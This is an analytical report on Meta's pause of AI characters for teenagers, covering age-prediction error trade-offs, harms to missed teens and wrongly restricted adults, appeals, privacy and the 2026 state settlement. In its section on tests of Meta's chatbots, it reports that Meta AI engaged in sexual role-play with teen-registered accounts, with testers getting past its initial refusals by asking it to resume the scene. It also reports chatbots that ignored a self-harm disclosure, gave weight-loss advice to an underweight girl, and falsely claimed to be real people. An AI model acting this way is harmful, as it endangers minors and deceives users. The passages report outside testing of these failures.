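The pause did change what would happen if Meta caught her. Let *A* be the harm that the adult characters do her, and *L* the harm that the limited group would have done. Before the pause, catching her would have moved her from the adult characters to the limited group, so missing her left her worse off by *A* − *L*. Catching her now leaves her with no characters, so missing her leaves her worse off by *A*. If *A* is 9 and *L* is 1, that difference has risen from 8 to 9. If the limited characters did her a little good, so that *L* is −1, it has fallen from 10 to 9. Unless the limited characters were much more harmful or helpful than that, catching missed teens does about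 as much good as it did in 2025.

The pause may also have created new missed teens. Suppose 1,000 teenagers who gave their real birthdays each suffered 1 unit of harm from using the limited characters. The pause spares them those 1,000 units, but each one who responds by opening an adult account that Meta fails to detect now suffers 9 units. If more than 111 of them, or about 11%, end up on such accounts, the pause does this group more harm than good.

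In general, the break-even share is *L* ÷ *A*. If the limited characters did only half a unit of harm, the break-even share would be just under 6%. In the earlier example of second accounts, 57 of 946 blocked teens, or about 6%, regained access. Whether the pause helped teenagers overall may therefore depend on how harmful the limited characters were, and Meta has published nothing on that.

### Meta's rules and the tests of its chatbots

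Meta's internal rules once allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but barred them from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carried a Reuters review of the rules, a document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

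Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Spokesman Andy Stone called them errors that conflicted with Meta's policies and acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. The document is good evidence of what Meta's trainers could allow in 2025, but it doesn't show how often a chatbot behaved that way with a real child.

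Wall Street Journal reporters tested the behaviour in hundreds of conversations over several months, some from Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds. In January 2025 Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with those accounts, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. It often refused at first or moved to a tamer subject, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the previous scene.

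Meta called the testing manipulative and said the use it depicted was so "manufactured" that it was "hypothetical". Even so, it built a version of Meta AI for registered teenagers that would not go beyond kissing.

After that change, Meta AI still often allowed romantic scenarios with users who said in the conversation that they were underage. The protection seems to have depended on the registered birthday, so a missed teen who mentioned her age in a chat could not rely on it.

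The Journal gave no failure rate, and its testers were trying to make the chatbots fail, so Meta's objection is reasonable as a point about typical users. But a teenager who wants a romantic conversation would push the chatbots in much the same way. People familiar with the product also told the Journal that users mainly turned to the characters for companionship, often with romantic overtones.

In May 2025 the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and officials from 27 other states wrote to Meta about sexual role-play with minors. Their letter relies on the Journal's article for its account of the chatbots' behaviour, so it is not independent evidence.

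Common Sense Media (2025) ran separate tests using accounts with teen ages on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app. When a tester disclosed that she was harming herself, the chatbot offered no crisis resources. One character gave further weight-loss advice to a tester posing as a severely underweight girl. Others claimed to be real people, including one that said it had seen the tester "in the hallway" at school. The filters for sexual content had improved since the Journal's report but still failed at times. Common Sense Media called the safety failures regular but gave no rate.

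These testers used teen accounts, so they saw the chatbots with Meta's teen protections switched on. A teenager whom Meta mistakes for an adult is unlikely to be better protected. The results also suggest that the teen protections worked less well in 2025 than Meta intended. That no longer matters for the characters, because the pause removes them entirely for recognised teens rather than relying on a filter, but it still matters for the assistant, which those teens keep.

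The only percentage comes from the New Mexico case, in which Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness, cited internal Meta tests where its chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported that the tested product was unreleased, so the figure does not describe the characters teenagers were using. "Up to" also means that 67% was the worst result. Companies usually run such tests with prompts written to provoke failures, so even an overall rate of 67% would not mean that two in three ordinary conversations violated the policies.

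The tests show that Meta can measure failure rates. Knowing how often the adult characters fail when a user says she is 15 would be much more useful for judging the harm to a missed teenager.

### From chatbot failures to harm

A teenager may laugh at a chatbot's bad answer, ignore it or close the app, so a bad answer does not necessarily harm her. To estimate C_teen, researchers would have to follow the teenagers themselves.

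Surveys mainly measure how many teenagers use AI companions, not how many are harmed. *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* (Ortutay, 2025) cites a Common Sense Media study in which more than 70% of teens had used AI companions and half used them regularly. Those figures are not specific to Meta. If companions seriously harmed 1% of regular users, one teenager in 200 would be affected, and a survey about use would not detect it.

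Individual cases show how severe the harm might be. Families have sued chatbot companies, alleging that the products drove teenagers to suicide. 404 Media reported that two families who sued Character.AI in December 2024 also blamed its chatbots for self-mutilation, isolation and violence. These are allegations against another company, and cause is hard to establish in a single case, since a teenager may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. Even a proven case would not show how often such harm occurs.

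An experiment could separate cause from coincidence by giving some teenagers access at random and comparing them with the rest, but no ethics board is likely to let researchers assign 15-year-olds to the adult characters. In April 2025 Lauren Girouard-Hallam, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how children relate to technology, told The Wall Street Journal that it was too early to discuss meaningfully how such chatbots help or harm child development. The newspaper expected rigorous studies of young users to take at least another year.

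Researchers could use the pause as a substitute for such an experiment. If Meta blocks every account with a score above 10%, a teenager who scores 11% loses the characters and one who scores 9% keeps them, although the two are probably very similar in other ways. Researchers could survey teenagers on both sides of the line about their sleep, mood and friendships, and attribute any sudden difference at 10% to the block. They would need Meta's scores, the teenagers' true ages and their families' consent. If Meta uses one label for the characters and for Teen Accounts, the comparison would measure the combined effect of both restrictions.

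### Are missed teens at greater risk than other teens?

Even a good estimate for the average teenager might be too low for missed teens, because they are not a random sample. The argument has three premises:

1. Some teens claim to be adults in order to reach features that are closed to teens.
2. The teens who most want the AI characters have the most reason to do this.
3. Those teens will use the characters more, or in riskier ways, and so come to more harm.

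If all three are true, the average missed teen suffers more from the characters than the average teen would if Meta let everyone in.

The first premise is true of some accounts, but many users gave a false birthday as children, only to join. Ofcom surveyed British children in August 2024, a month after Meta opened AI Studio in the United States only. The false birthdays Ofcom counted therefore had almost nothing to do with AI characters.

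The adult ages that Ofcom found on younger children's profiles also suggest that many of these children picked an early birth year rather than claiming to be exactly 13. A 12-year-old whose profile gives an adult age has added at least six years. If she had claimed to be exactly 13 when she joined, she would have joined at 7 or younger.

The second premise is more plausible for accounts opened since spring 2025, when Meta closed AI Studio to accounts with minors' birthdays, and even more plausible for those opened since the pause. But no known evidence links false birthdays to chatbot use. Meta could look for it by comparing the number of new adult accounts used for little except talking to characters before and after January 2026, and by asking a random sample of their owners to prove their ages.

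On the third premise, Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, worried in an internal email that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions. He did not cite usage data. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) reported the email from the New Mexico court filings, which Meta said the state had cherry-picked.

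Common Sense Media gives a more general reason, which is that teens who take one kind of risk online are much more likely to take others. If so, even a girl who entered a false birthday at age 10 may be at higher risk than her classmates. But strong interest doesn't necessarily make a teenager vulnerable. One who spends an hour every night writing a fantasy story with a wizard character is a heavy user and may be perfectly well.

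An example with invented figures shows how much the argument could matter. Suppose 10% of teens would suffer 30 units of harm from how they use the adult characters, and the other 90% would suffer 1 unit, for an average of 3.9. Teens with childhood birthdays have the same mix. Among teens who claimed adulthood to get the characters, 60% are in the high-harm group, so their average is 18.4. Wrongly restricting an adult does 1 unit of harm.

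| Share of missed teens who lied to get the characters | Average harm per missed teen | Threshold for blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9 | 20% |
| 20% | 6.8 | 13% |
| 50% | 11.2 | 8% |

So the argument can matter even if most false birthdays are innocent. But adults who open the characters also want them more than the average adult does, and lose more when Meta blocks them by mistake. The threshold depends on the ratio between the harm of missing a teenager and the harm of blocking an adult, so if selection raised both in the same proportion, the threshold would stay the same.

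The argument is most useful for setting different thresholds for different kinds of accounts. On the figures above, the threshold should be about 20% for an account that is ten years old and has an adult birthday. It should be about 5% for a new account used only for characters, because if the owner is a teenager, they probably lied about their age to get access to the characters. Meta could apply both thresholds without knowing why any particular teenager gave a false birthday.

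### Benefits, substitutes and brief use

C_teen should be a net figure, so any good the characters do a teenager reduces it. Mosseri and Wang mentioned help with schoolwork, coding and graphic design, but teens whom Meta recognises as teens can still get that from the assistant. Common Sense Media, which wants Meta to keep under-18s off its chatbots until it rebuilds them, found that Meta AI sometimes gave affirming answers to teens with questions about their sexuality or gender, and that it supplied crisis resources, though unreliably. An affirming answer could mean a lot to a teenager who can't ask anyone at home. But these findings, like those about the chatbot's failures, describe what it wrote and don't show that anyone was better off afterwards.

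Catching a teen also does less good if she moves to another company's chatbot. Suppose the adult characters would do each teen 9 units of harm and half of blocked teens switch to a rival. Catching a teen then prevents 6.75 units of harm on average if the rival is half as harmful, and none if it is twice as harmful.

Meta may know more than anyone about which case is closer to the truth. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one round of the tests, finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. One spreadsheet held 3,748 prompts, at least 239 of them about sex or romance. The contractors logged the replies, so Meta could compare its rivals' failure rates with its own, but the public figures cover only the prompts.

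Many missed teens will suffer no harm because they barely use the characters. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that chatbots were not yet hugely popular among Meta's three billion users. If only one missed teen in ten opens a character, an average of 9 units per missed teen means 90 units for each one who does. That figure would be hard to defend for a teen who asks What Lens Bro a single question about cameras.

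Brief use is probably harmless in most cases, but not all. A Meta employee wrote in an internal note that in several tests the AI had produced inappropriate content "within a few prompts", even after the tester claimed to be 13. Girouard-Hallam thought that companionship chatbots should be used in moderation, if at all. The serious harm probably falls on a small number of teenagers who use the characters heavily or are already unwell, so an average across all teenagers would not show it.

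### Making a miss less harmful

Meta could also reduce the harm to teenagers it misses by changing how the adult characters behave. If a user who gave an adult birthday mentions that she is in tenth grade, the character could end any romantic role-play at once. An adult who was joking or writing fiction would lose one conversation, a much smaller harm than losing access to the characters altogether.

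Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, has argued for limits on what the chatbots may do. He told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that his state's court order directly bans romantic and sexualised chatbot interactions with minors but the national settlement does not. Such a ban can protect a missed teen only if the chatbot responds to signs of her age in the conversation, because the birthday on her account is wrong.

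Meta could also postpone the age check until the risk is higher. A user with a 5% chance of being a teen could ask a character about cameras without interruption, and Meta would request a selfie only if the chats became long or romantic. Meta would ask fewer adults and still reach the teenagers most at risk. The disadvantage is less privacy, because Meta would have to classify intimate conversations to decide whom to ask.

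## What a wrongly restricted adult costs

When Meta asks for selfies to catch teenagers, it also asks some adults whose accounts look like a teenager's. These adults can lose the AI characters and the adult settings on the rest of their accounts until they prove their age. These burdens fall on different people, so the single C_adult in the cost rule can hide large differences between them.

### Losing the characters

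An adult who has never opened an AI character may not notice the block, and one who only wants camera advice can ask Meta AI. The loss is greater for adults who use the characters for company, which people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal described as the characters' main use. A 19-year-old who has moved to a new city and talks to the same character every evening could suddenly lose access to it. Nobody appears to have studied adults whom Meta cut off by mistake, so any estimate of how much this hurts them is a guess.

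An adult whom Meta mistakes for a teen would probably also lose access to any character she built, and she could not rebuild it because nobody can create new ones now. Meta has not said whether other people can still use a public character after its builder's account becomes a Teen Account. Young adult creators with teenage fans are probably most at risk, because age prediction is based partly on a user's followers.

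### Losing the adult account

If Meta uses one label for both AI characters and Teen Accounts, an adult wrongly labeled a teen loses her adult account settings as well as the characters. PhoneArena reported that teen settings make an account private and stop its owner from messaging people she doesn't know. Meta said in September 2025 that suspected teens also can't broadcast live or turn off the setting that hides unwanted images in private messages. A 23-year-old who sells pottery on Instagram could lose customers under these settings even if she has never used a chatbot. The daily time limits in the August 2026 settlement would add to her losses.

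Teen Accounts are also designed for users who have a parent to approve changes. Meta says on its Family Center site that teens need a parent's permission to loosen the default "13+" content setting, which parents can give only through the supervision tools. A 30-year-old misclassified as a teen has no sensible way to get that permission. Teens under 16 need approval for other changes too. The software gives Meta only an age band for her, and Meta has not said whether it would treat her as 15 or 17.

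The content filter can also hide information that matters to adults. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), an American digital rights group, notes that Meta has applied its nudity rules inconsistently to posts about breast cancer and self-examination. Meta has also cited its rules on restricted goods to justify removing information about abortion medication. It uses the same categories of rules to decide which content and accounts to hide from teens, so a 25-year-old in a Teen Account could miss a post about how to check for lumps.

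### The way back

An adult who wants to appeal first has to realise that Meta has reclassified her as a teen, and she could easily dismiss the prompt about updated safety settings as routine. Meta has not described a separate notice for adults who lose access to the characters.

It is unclear where a wrongly restricted adult should go for help. The security company Bitdefender says users can't switch a flagged account back by hand, but have to update their date of birth and may have to verify their age. That advice suits someone who entered the wrong date, but this adult's date is already correct, and Meta does not appear to have published instructions for her.

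The clearest official description of how to regain access comes from Australia, where a law bars under-16s from some social media. The eSafety Commissioner's *Information from age-restricted platforms* says that people aged 16 or over who lose access to Facebook or Instagram by mistake can confirm their age through Yoti with either a video selfie or a government-issued identity document. In its May 2026 post, Meta named the same two options for users it suspects of misrepresenting their age, so a wrongly flagged adult elsewhere probably has the same choice.

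If she chooses the selfie, she needs good light and an uncovered face, and has to turn her head as instructed. Meta's *How does video selfie age verification work on Instagram?* says that Meta then sends one image from the recording to Yoti. Yoti says it receives no other details about her. She can keep using Instagram while she waits, and gets the result in a notification. The help page has a 2023 copyright date and says the feature is available only in some countries.

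The document check is slower and reveals more. On its help page about uploaded documents, Meta says it uses software and human reviewers and may involve outside companies. The most specific times come from a page on Meta Accounts, which people use with Meta's Quest headsets. Meta says there that a review can take up to 48 hours and that it stores the document encrypted for 30 days. Those times may not apply to an age appeal on Instagram, although the 30 days match what Meta promised Instagram users in 2022.

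| | Video selfie | Identity document |
|---|---|---|
| What she submits | A recording of her face | A photo of the document |
| Who examines it | Yoti's software | Software, and possibly staff at Meta or another company |
| Longest stated wait | 20 minutes | 48 hours |
| How long companies keep it | Until Yoti has sent Meta the estimate | 30 days at Meta, or until the check is complete at Yoti |
| Likely reasons for failure | She looks under 18, or the light is poor | The photo is blurry, or the document has expired |

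Companies may keep documents for longer in other identity checks. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American nonprofit, notes that Facebook asks permission to store an encrypted document for up to a year to help detect impostors. Users can refuse in their security settings.

Instagram once offered a third way to verify age, without a selfie or a document. Meta's *Introducing New Ways to Verify Age on Instagram* (2022) describes "social vouching", in which three mutual followers aged 18 or over confirmed a user's age within three days. Meta's May 2026 post does not mention it. Vouching would help an adult who has no passport, but a 17-year-old could ask three older friends to lie for her.

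An adult who fails the selfie check can presumably try a document next, and the August 2026 settlement gives her a right to appeal. The settlement also requires Meta to take steps against cheating, including limits on repeated attempts. Without limits, a 17-year-old could retake the selfie until the software wrongly passed them. But the same limits could block an adult who took her selfie in a dark room.

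An adult who passes an age check may also have to take another. EFF quotes a clause that requires Meta to monitor users it has assessed as adults and to check them again if their conduct suggests that they got around the first check. Meta treats anyone who refuses as a teen user. A young teacher whose account still looks like a teenager's could pass in March and get another request in September.

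### Why appeals understate the errors

Meta does not appear to have published how many people appeal a teen classification or how many succeed. Social Media Today reported in August 2026 that Meta had removed access to more than 750,000 accounts under the Australian ban, but gave no figure for accounts restored. Other companies' systems also restrict adults by mistake. OECD's *YouTube's AI Age Verification System Falsely Restricts Adult Users* (2025), an AI-generated incident summary, describes adults who had to take further steps to prove their age, but does not give their number.

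Even complete appeal figures would leave out many errors. In the earlier example, a service wrongly restricts 9,500 adults. If 40% appealed and 95% of those appeals succeeded, the successful appeals would account for 3,610 errors and leave out the other 5,890.

| Outcome | Calculation | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal and regain access | 9,500 × 40% × 95% | 3,610 |
| Appeal and fail | 9,500 × 40% × 5% | 190 |
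| Never appeal | 9,500 × 60% | 5,700 |

The service restores 3,610 adults and leaves 5,890 restricted. If it counted only successful appeals as errors, it would report that 6.7% of its 53,500 flagged accounts belonged to adults, when the true share is 17.8%.

Some flagged teenagers appeal too, which makes the success rate hard to interpret. If 10% of the 44,000 flagged teens appeal and 8% of those pass the check, another 352 people get the characters back. The service would then grant 3,962 of 8,200 appeals, or 48%. From that rate, a manager might correctly conclude that roughly half of the people who appeal are lying, or wrongly conclude that the process fails half of all adults.

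A company can also reduce its apparent error rate by making appeals harder. If the service dropped the selfie option and only 20% of the wrongly restricted adults were willing to send a document, successful adult appeals would fall to 1,805, and the software would seem twice as accurate despite having made the same mistakes.

To estimate how many adults were wrongly restricted but never appealed, the service could randomly select 1,000 flagged users who didn't appeal and offer them an easy, well-explained age check. In the example, about 126 of them would be adults. Some would still refuse the check, but the result would be much more informative than a count of appeals.

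### What an appeal does to the threshold

An appeal process reduces the average harm of a wrong restriction, so it should also affect the threshold for blocking the characters. Suppose that, leaving aside the wait, losing the characters does an adult 1 unit of harm and a check does 0.2. The checks then do 760 units of harm to the 3,800 adults who appeal, and losing the characters does another 5,890 units to the 5,890 who remain restricted. The total is 6,650 units, or 0.7 for each of the 9,500 adults, compared with 1 without appeals. If missing a teen does 9 units of harm, the best threshold falls from 10% to about 7%.

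The reduction matters more if she also loses her adult account. With one label and a combined loss of 6 units, the average loss falls to 3.8 units. This lowers the threshold in the earlier example, where missing a teen is a loss of 14 units, from 30% to about 21%. A company can therefore justify flagging more people if it has a good appeal process than if it hides the appeal button.

This calculation treats everyone who remains restricted alike, but adults don't appeal for different reasons. Many of the 5,700 who never appeal may not use the characters and so lose almost nothing. Others may have missed the notice, have no document, or not trust Meta with one. They could lose more than the average adult, and an appeal count can't distinguish them from people who don't care.

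### Adults who look young or have no documents

A 95% success rate is probably too high for 18- and 19-year-olds, whom age prediction and selfie tools are both likely to misjudge. Suppose these two ages each made up a quarter of the 9,500 adults, and all of them tried the selfie tool from the earlier calculation. With its error rates of 32% at 18 and 8% at 19, about 950 would fail and need a document.

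Ofcom recommends that services use a "challenge age", a pass mark above the real minimum, so that borderline users have to provide better evidence. This would wrongly restrict more adults. With a pass mark of 20, the same tool would let through only about 1% of 17-year-olds, instead of 32%, but it would also turn away 92% of 18-year-olds, 68% of 19-year-olds and 32% of 20-year-olds. That may be a good trade if most of them can easily show a driving licence, but it is a poor one for those who can't.

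Meta lists only a passport or a driving licence for age checks through Yoti. A 19-year-old who doesn't drive and has never travelled abroad may have neither. Meta's general list of accepted documents lets people without government identification send two other items, such as a student card and a library card. But that list is for confirming a name or recovering an account, and such cards may be useless for proving age because many show no date of birth.

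When people send two non-government documents, Meta requires the name on them to match the name they want on their profile. This could be difficult for a transgender woman whose cards still carry her old name. Users can cover non-essential details, such as an address, with paper before they take the photo, but Meta rejects photos edited afterwards.

The same people may also be more likely to need a document. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* summarises a 2025 article by Aliya Bhatia for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit that opposes broad age-verification mandates. Bhatia wrote that an age estimate of 15 to 19 is useless to a service that needs to know whether someone is 18, so the service may ask for identification. She also wrote that face-scanning tools are more likely to misjudge some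 groups, including transgender people and people with disabilities that affect their appearance.

Other services accept more kinds of evidence that a user is an adult. Ofcom found that social media services relying on age prediction sometimes accepted credit card checks or an age estimate based on the user's email address. Another service in its sample treated an account created before 2012 as a sign that the owner was an adult. Meta could do the same without asking the owners of old accounts for anything, but this would not help the 19-year-old without a passport.

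### The privacy objection

The privacy objection also applies to adults whom the software classifies correctly. In the example of a million people who claim to be adults, the service analyses 950,000 adults to catch 44,000 teens, or about 22 adults for every teen. It wrongly flags some of those adults, who may then have to reveal their faces or identities to dispute the result. *Meta uses AI profiling to infer user age, enforce teen restrictions*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, criticises Meta for profiling everyone first and using Yoti, its existing age-checking provider, only when somebody contests the outcome.

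Other services also commonly move users from an age estimate to an identity document. Three of the four dating services that Ofcom examined offered most users only a face scan and kept photo identification for special cases, such as appeals. The people who hand over the most sensitive evidence may therefore be those whose age the software has already estimated wrongly.

Such evidence can be exposed in a data breach. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord disclosed that attackers had gained access to an outside vendor's system and may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, according to ComplexDiscovery. The vendor had used the photos to review age-related appeals. Some of those users were presumably minors, but the others were in the same position as an adult who disputes Meta's classification.

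Discord's experience shows why deletion matters, though not how likely a breach is at Meta or Yoti. If a service receives 3,800 documents spread evenly over a year and keeps each for 30 days, a thief who breaks in will find about 310 of them, compared with all 3,800 if the service keeps each for a year.

The August settlement requires Meta to delete evidence it collects solely for age checks on users in the participating states. Meta may keep this evidence only as long as it needs to decide someone's age, and must then queue it for deletion immediately. EFF objects that Meta can take a "reasonable period of time" to finish the deletion, because the settlement doesn't define "reasonable." The rule also seems to exclude the posts, likes and friendships Meta uses to predict age, because Meta collects them for other purposes too.

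The rule doesn't cover the result of the check either, so Meta can keep a record of whether it classified someone as an adult or a teen. This is a gap in privacy, but it can also help an adult who has proved her age, because Meta has less reason to ask her again.

Besides its concerns about data security, EFF argues that the settlement threatens everyone's anonymity and gives adults no new privacy protection in return. In its statement on the settlement, EFF also warned that states could use the data for other investigations, including criminal cases about abortion or gender-affirming care. A woman who uses a pseudonym to discuss an abortion may therefore prefer a Teen Account to sending Meta her driving licence. That choice protects her identity but limits what she can read and whom she can contact, so she loses some freedom of expression as well as convenience.

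Refusing an age check may have consequences even for adults whom Meta has never flagged. EFF says that people who open a new account and don't go through an age check within two weeks will be treated as teens, whatever age they state. But the clause EFF quotes makes an exception for people who state an adult age and gives them a separate set of protections, so their default treatment may be milder than EFF's summary suggests.

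In a statement to Fortune, reported by Gioino, Kate Ruane of CDT welcomed tools that give children and parents more choice. But she saw "significant risks to everyone's privacy and free expression rights online" because the settlement will subject all users to "invasive age assurance".

### Asking few people, or asking everyone once

One reply is that age prediction requires nothing from most people. In the example, the service leaves 946,500 of the million users alone, and only 8,200 go through an appeal. Services that rely on prediction made a similar case to Ofcom, citing privacy and proportionality. A service that demanded a passport from every adult would collect far more sensitive evidence and turn away more adults who lack one.

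This is a good argument against checking everyone's documents, but it doesn't answer the complaint about profiling. A user can refuse to take a selfie, but she may never know that software has analysed her friendships to estimate her age. Meta already analyses much of this activity to choose posts and advertisements, so using her likes and follows to estimate her age may intrude only a little more. The intrusion is larger if Meta also has to study her family photos or intimate conversations.

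In a related reply, Rescorla and colleagues suggest that people may feel less need for anonymity on services where they already have to identify themselves and have a long-term relationship. That is reasonable for someone who uses Facebook under her own name but weaker for the woman with the pseudonym. The researchers acknowledge that some such services allow pseudonymous or anonymous use.

Services can also wait to request an age check until a user tries to open something restricted. Five of the social media services in Ofcom's sample do this for adult content or features, and few of their users complete a check. If Meta did the same for AI characters without first profiling everyone, adults who never open them would be neither analyzed nor asked for proof of age. Adults who do open them would have to prove their age, including many who would not have been asked under age prediction.

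Meta proposes that app stores or operating systems provide apps with verified ages, so a user would prove her age only once, when she sets up a phone or downloads an app. Meta calls this "privacy-preserving" because dozens of companies would no longer need to run separate checks. It would also spare a 19-year-old from proving her age again in every app that mistakes her for a minor.

Whether the proposal reduces the number of checks depends on the alternative. If 12 apps each demanded proof from a million people, they would make 12 million checks. A store could replace these with 1 million. But if each app predicted users' ages and checked only those who appealed, 8,200 appeals per app would add up to 98,400 checks. It would take about 122 such apps to exceed the store's 1 million. Meta's privacy argument is therefore strong if every app would otherwise check every user, but weak if apps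 would check only the few who appeal a prediction.

A central check would also make each mistake more serious, because an adult whom the store misclassified could lose adult features in all her apps at once, though one successful appeal could restore them all. Biometric Update sees the proposal as an attempt to shift responsibility to app store operators. Meta's argument could still be right, but its interest in the outcome is a reason to look for independent evidence. Ofcom plans to consider app store protections in a report due by January 2027.

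## Who sets the acceptable error rate

Meta alone chose the threshold for the pause in January 2026, and nobody outside the company could make it catch a given share of teens. A federal court order of 26 August 2026 now limits the share of American teenagers whom Meta's age checks may misclassify as adults on Instagram and Facebook. The order sets no limit on how many adults Meta may misclassify as teenagers, and its section on Meta's duties to teens doesn't mention AI characters.

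### The consent judgment

The order is a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge makes legally binding. According to ComplexDiscovery, 33 states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and 29 of them went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later the parties asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to approve a settlement, and she did so the same day. Meta denies the allegations. Forty-seven states (all but Florida, New Mexico and Texas) joined the agreement, along with the District of Columbia and three territories.

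JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) points out that the agreement imposes binding restrictions on Meta rather than leaving the changes to company policy. The AI character pause is still company policy, so Meta could end it or raise its threshold at any time without asking a court.

The agreement took effect on 27 August, as PPC Land (2026) reported, so the first accuracy deadline falls in August 2027 and the second a year later. Until then, Meta can choose its threshold about as freely as it could in January.

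The accuracy rules in Section II.A of the agreement cap the miss rate for 13-to-17-year-olds. The caps depend on the teenager's age and on whether Meta built the method or licensed it from another company.

| Method | Deadline | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by Meta | August 2027 | 7% | 14% |
| Built by Meta | August 2028 | 5% | 10% |
| Licensed from a vendor | August 2027 | 3% | 10% |

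Age prediction is Meta's own method, so the looser error limits apply to it. The stricter limits should apply to Yoti's selfie estimates. Meta can't avoid the stricter limits by copying a vendor's product, because a clause that EFF reproduces treats a functionally identical in-house tool as if Meta had licensed it.

The agreement presumes that Meta is complying if it uses a licensed method that has a current outside certification and runs it as the vendor specifies. Meta's own methods have looser limits but don't get this presumption, and the company has to oversee them continuously. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer the selfie tool, though Meta would then have to ask many more people for selfies.

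The agreement lets Meta set the threshold. Even if its software can flag few adults while missing only 4% of 14-year-olds, Meta may still raise the threshold until the software misses 7%, at least in the first year.

### Testing and the auditor

An accredited outside tester must test every method once a year. The reliability of a pass will depend partly on how many teenagers take part. If a method with a true miss rate of 12% were tested on 400 people aged 16 or 17, it would score at or below the 10% ceiling by luck about one time in eight.

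An independent auditor checks Meta's compliance more broadly. According to ComplexDiscovery, the auditor reports to a committee of at most six attorney general offices and can see raw data, internal documents and communications. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that the auditor may take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The auditor has far more access to Meta's age prediction than any researcher has had. It is unclear how much of what the auditor learns will become public.

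Under the agreement, the auditor starts work two months after the effective date, in late October 2026, and finishes 120 days after the fifth final report. Most of Meta's obligations last ten years, so for roughly the second half of that period, the annual tests will be the main outside check on the miss rates.

### Attempt limits, linked accounts and unassessed users

Besides the attempt limits and repeat checks described earlier, the agreement deals with second accounts, though less directly. Meta must give the auditor yearly data on the design and effectiveness of its "soft-matching" models, which presumably link accounts that seem to belong to the same person. According to EFF, parents who supervise a teenager's account will also receive any evidence Meta has of suspected secondary accounts. The father of the 16-year-old with two accounts could learn about the second one, but only if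 she had enrolled in supervision and Meta had linked the accounts. The provisions that EFF and ComplexDiscovery describe set no minimum share of second accounts that Meta must find.

Within a year, Meta must apply at least one age check to every Instagram and Facebook user in the settling states. The check can be age prediction, so most people may never notice it. Meta also has to consider age signals from Apple's and Google's app stores and operating systems.

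New users whom Meta hasn't yet assessed start with default protections. If Meta still hasn't assessed them after 14 days, it must treat them as teens, unless they stated an adult age. This exception matters for the pause because every teenager whom Meta has to find by prediction has stated an adult age. If the 16-year-old opened her second account in Ohio, the 14-day rule would not apply to her. She would probably keep access to the AI characters until the software had enough data on her activity to estimate her age.

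### An appeal but no ceiling for adults

Adults whom Meta mistakes for teens have much weaker protection. Meta must offer them a "Clear and Conspicuous" way to appeal, decide "in a timely manner" and explain the decision. EFF notes that the agreement sets no limit on how often Meta may make this mistake.

The agreement doesn't define "timely" with a number, although it requires Meta to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An adult who can't message her customers because Meta thinks she is 16 has no comparable deadline. The agreement also doesn't let private individuals sue to enforce it, so she would have to persuade a state attorney general to take an interest.

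If a rule limits only how many teens pass as adults, Meta can comply by mistaking more adults for teens. The face-scanning tool from the earlier calculation passes 0.4% of 13-to-15-year-olds as adults, well within the 3% ceiling, but it also passes 8% of 16-year-olds and 32% of 17-year-olds. If the two ages are equally common, its miss rate for the older group is 20%, twice the 10% limit. Meta could meet that limit by making the tool stricter, which would block more adults.

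Meta could fix this by raising the pass mark from 18 years to about 18 years and six and a half months, without improving the tool.

| | Pass mark of 18 | Pass mark of about 18½ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-to-17-year-olds passed as adults | 20% | 10% |
| 18-year-olds turned away | 32% | 52% |
| 19-year-olds turned away | 8% | 19% |

The tool would then comply, and a tester who measured only the miss rate would record an improvement, but more than half of the 18-year-olds who tried it would need a document instead.

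The same thing can happen with age prediction, on a larger scale. In the earlier example of a million users who claim to be adults, a 5% threshold missed 4,000 of the 50,000 teens, or 8%, and restricted 32,500 adults. Suppose a regulator required a miss rate of 5% among these teens. The service would have to find another 1,500 teens in the remaining 921,500 accounts, where about one in 230 belongs to a teen. If the software couldn't tell these accounts apart, the service would have to restrict about 344,000 more adults.

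That is 229 more adults wrongly flagged for each extra teen caught. The cost rule sets this ratio in advance and lets the software's quality determine both error rates, whereas a ceiling sets one error rate and lets the ratio vary. A ceiling works well with good software, but with poor software it can require wrongly flagging more adults per extra teen than almost anyone would defend. Adding a second ceiling, on the false alarm rate, would expose the problem, because Meta would then have to improve the software or admit that it couldn't meet both.

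Meta would probably ask many of these adults for a selfie rather than restrict them all. It also has a commercial reason not to flag adults carelessly, because each adult it treats as a teen falls under the settlement's default limit of two hours a day and sees fewer advertisements. This gives adults some protection, but less if they would lose only the AI characters, because they could still scroll through their feeds without that limit.

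The asymmetry is not very surprising given who negotiated the settlement. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, describes voluntary settlements as compromises between plaintiffs and defendants in which neither side gets everything. The states had sued over harm to children, and adults who might be mistaken for children had no lawyer of their own in the case.

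### Whether meeting the ceilings would make the pause effective

Meta might meet these ceilings and still enforce the pause poorly, because it is doubtful that they cover the teenagers Meta has to identify by predicting their age, count all the ways those teenagers get through, or apply everywhere the pause does.

#### Which teenagers the tester counts

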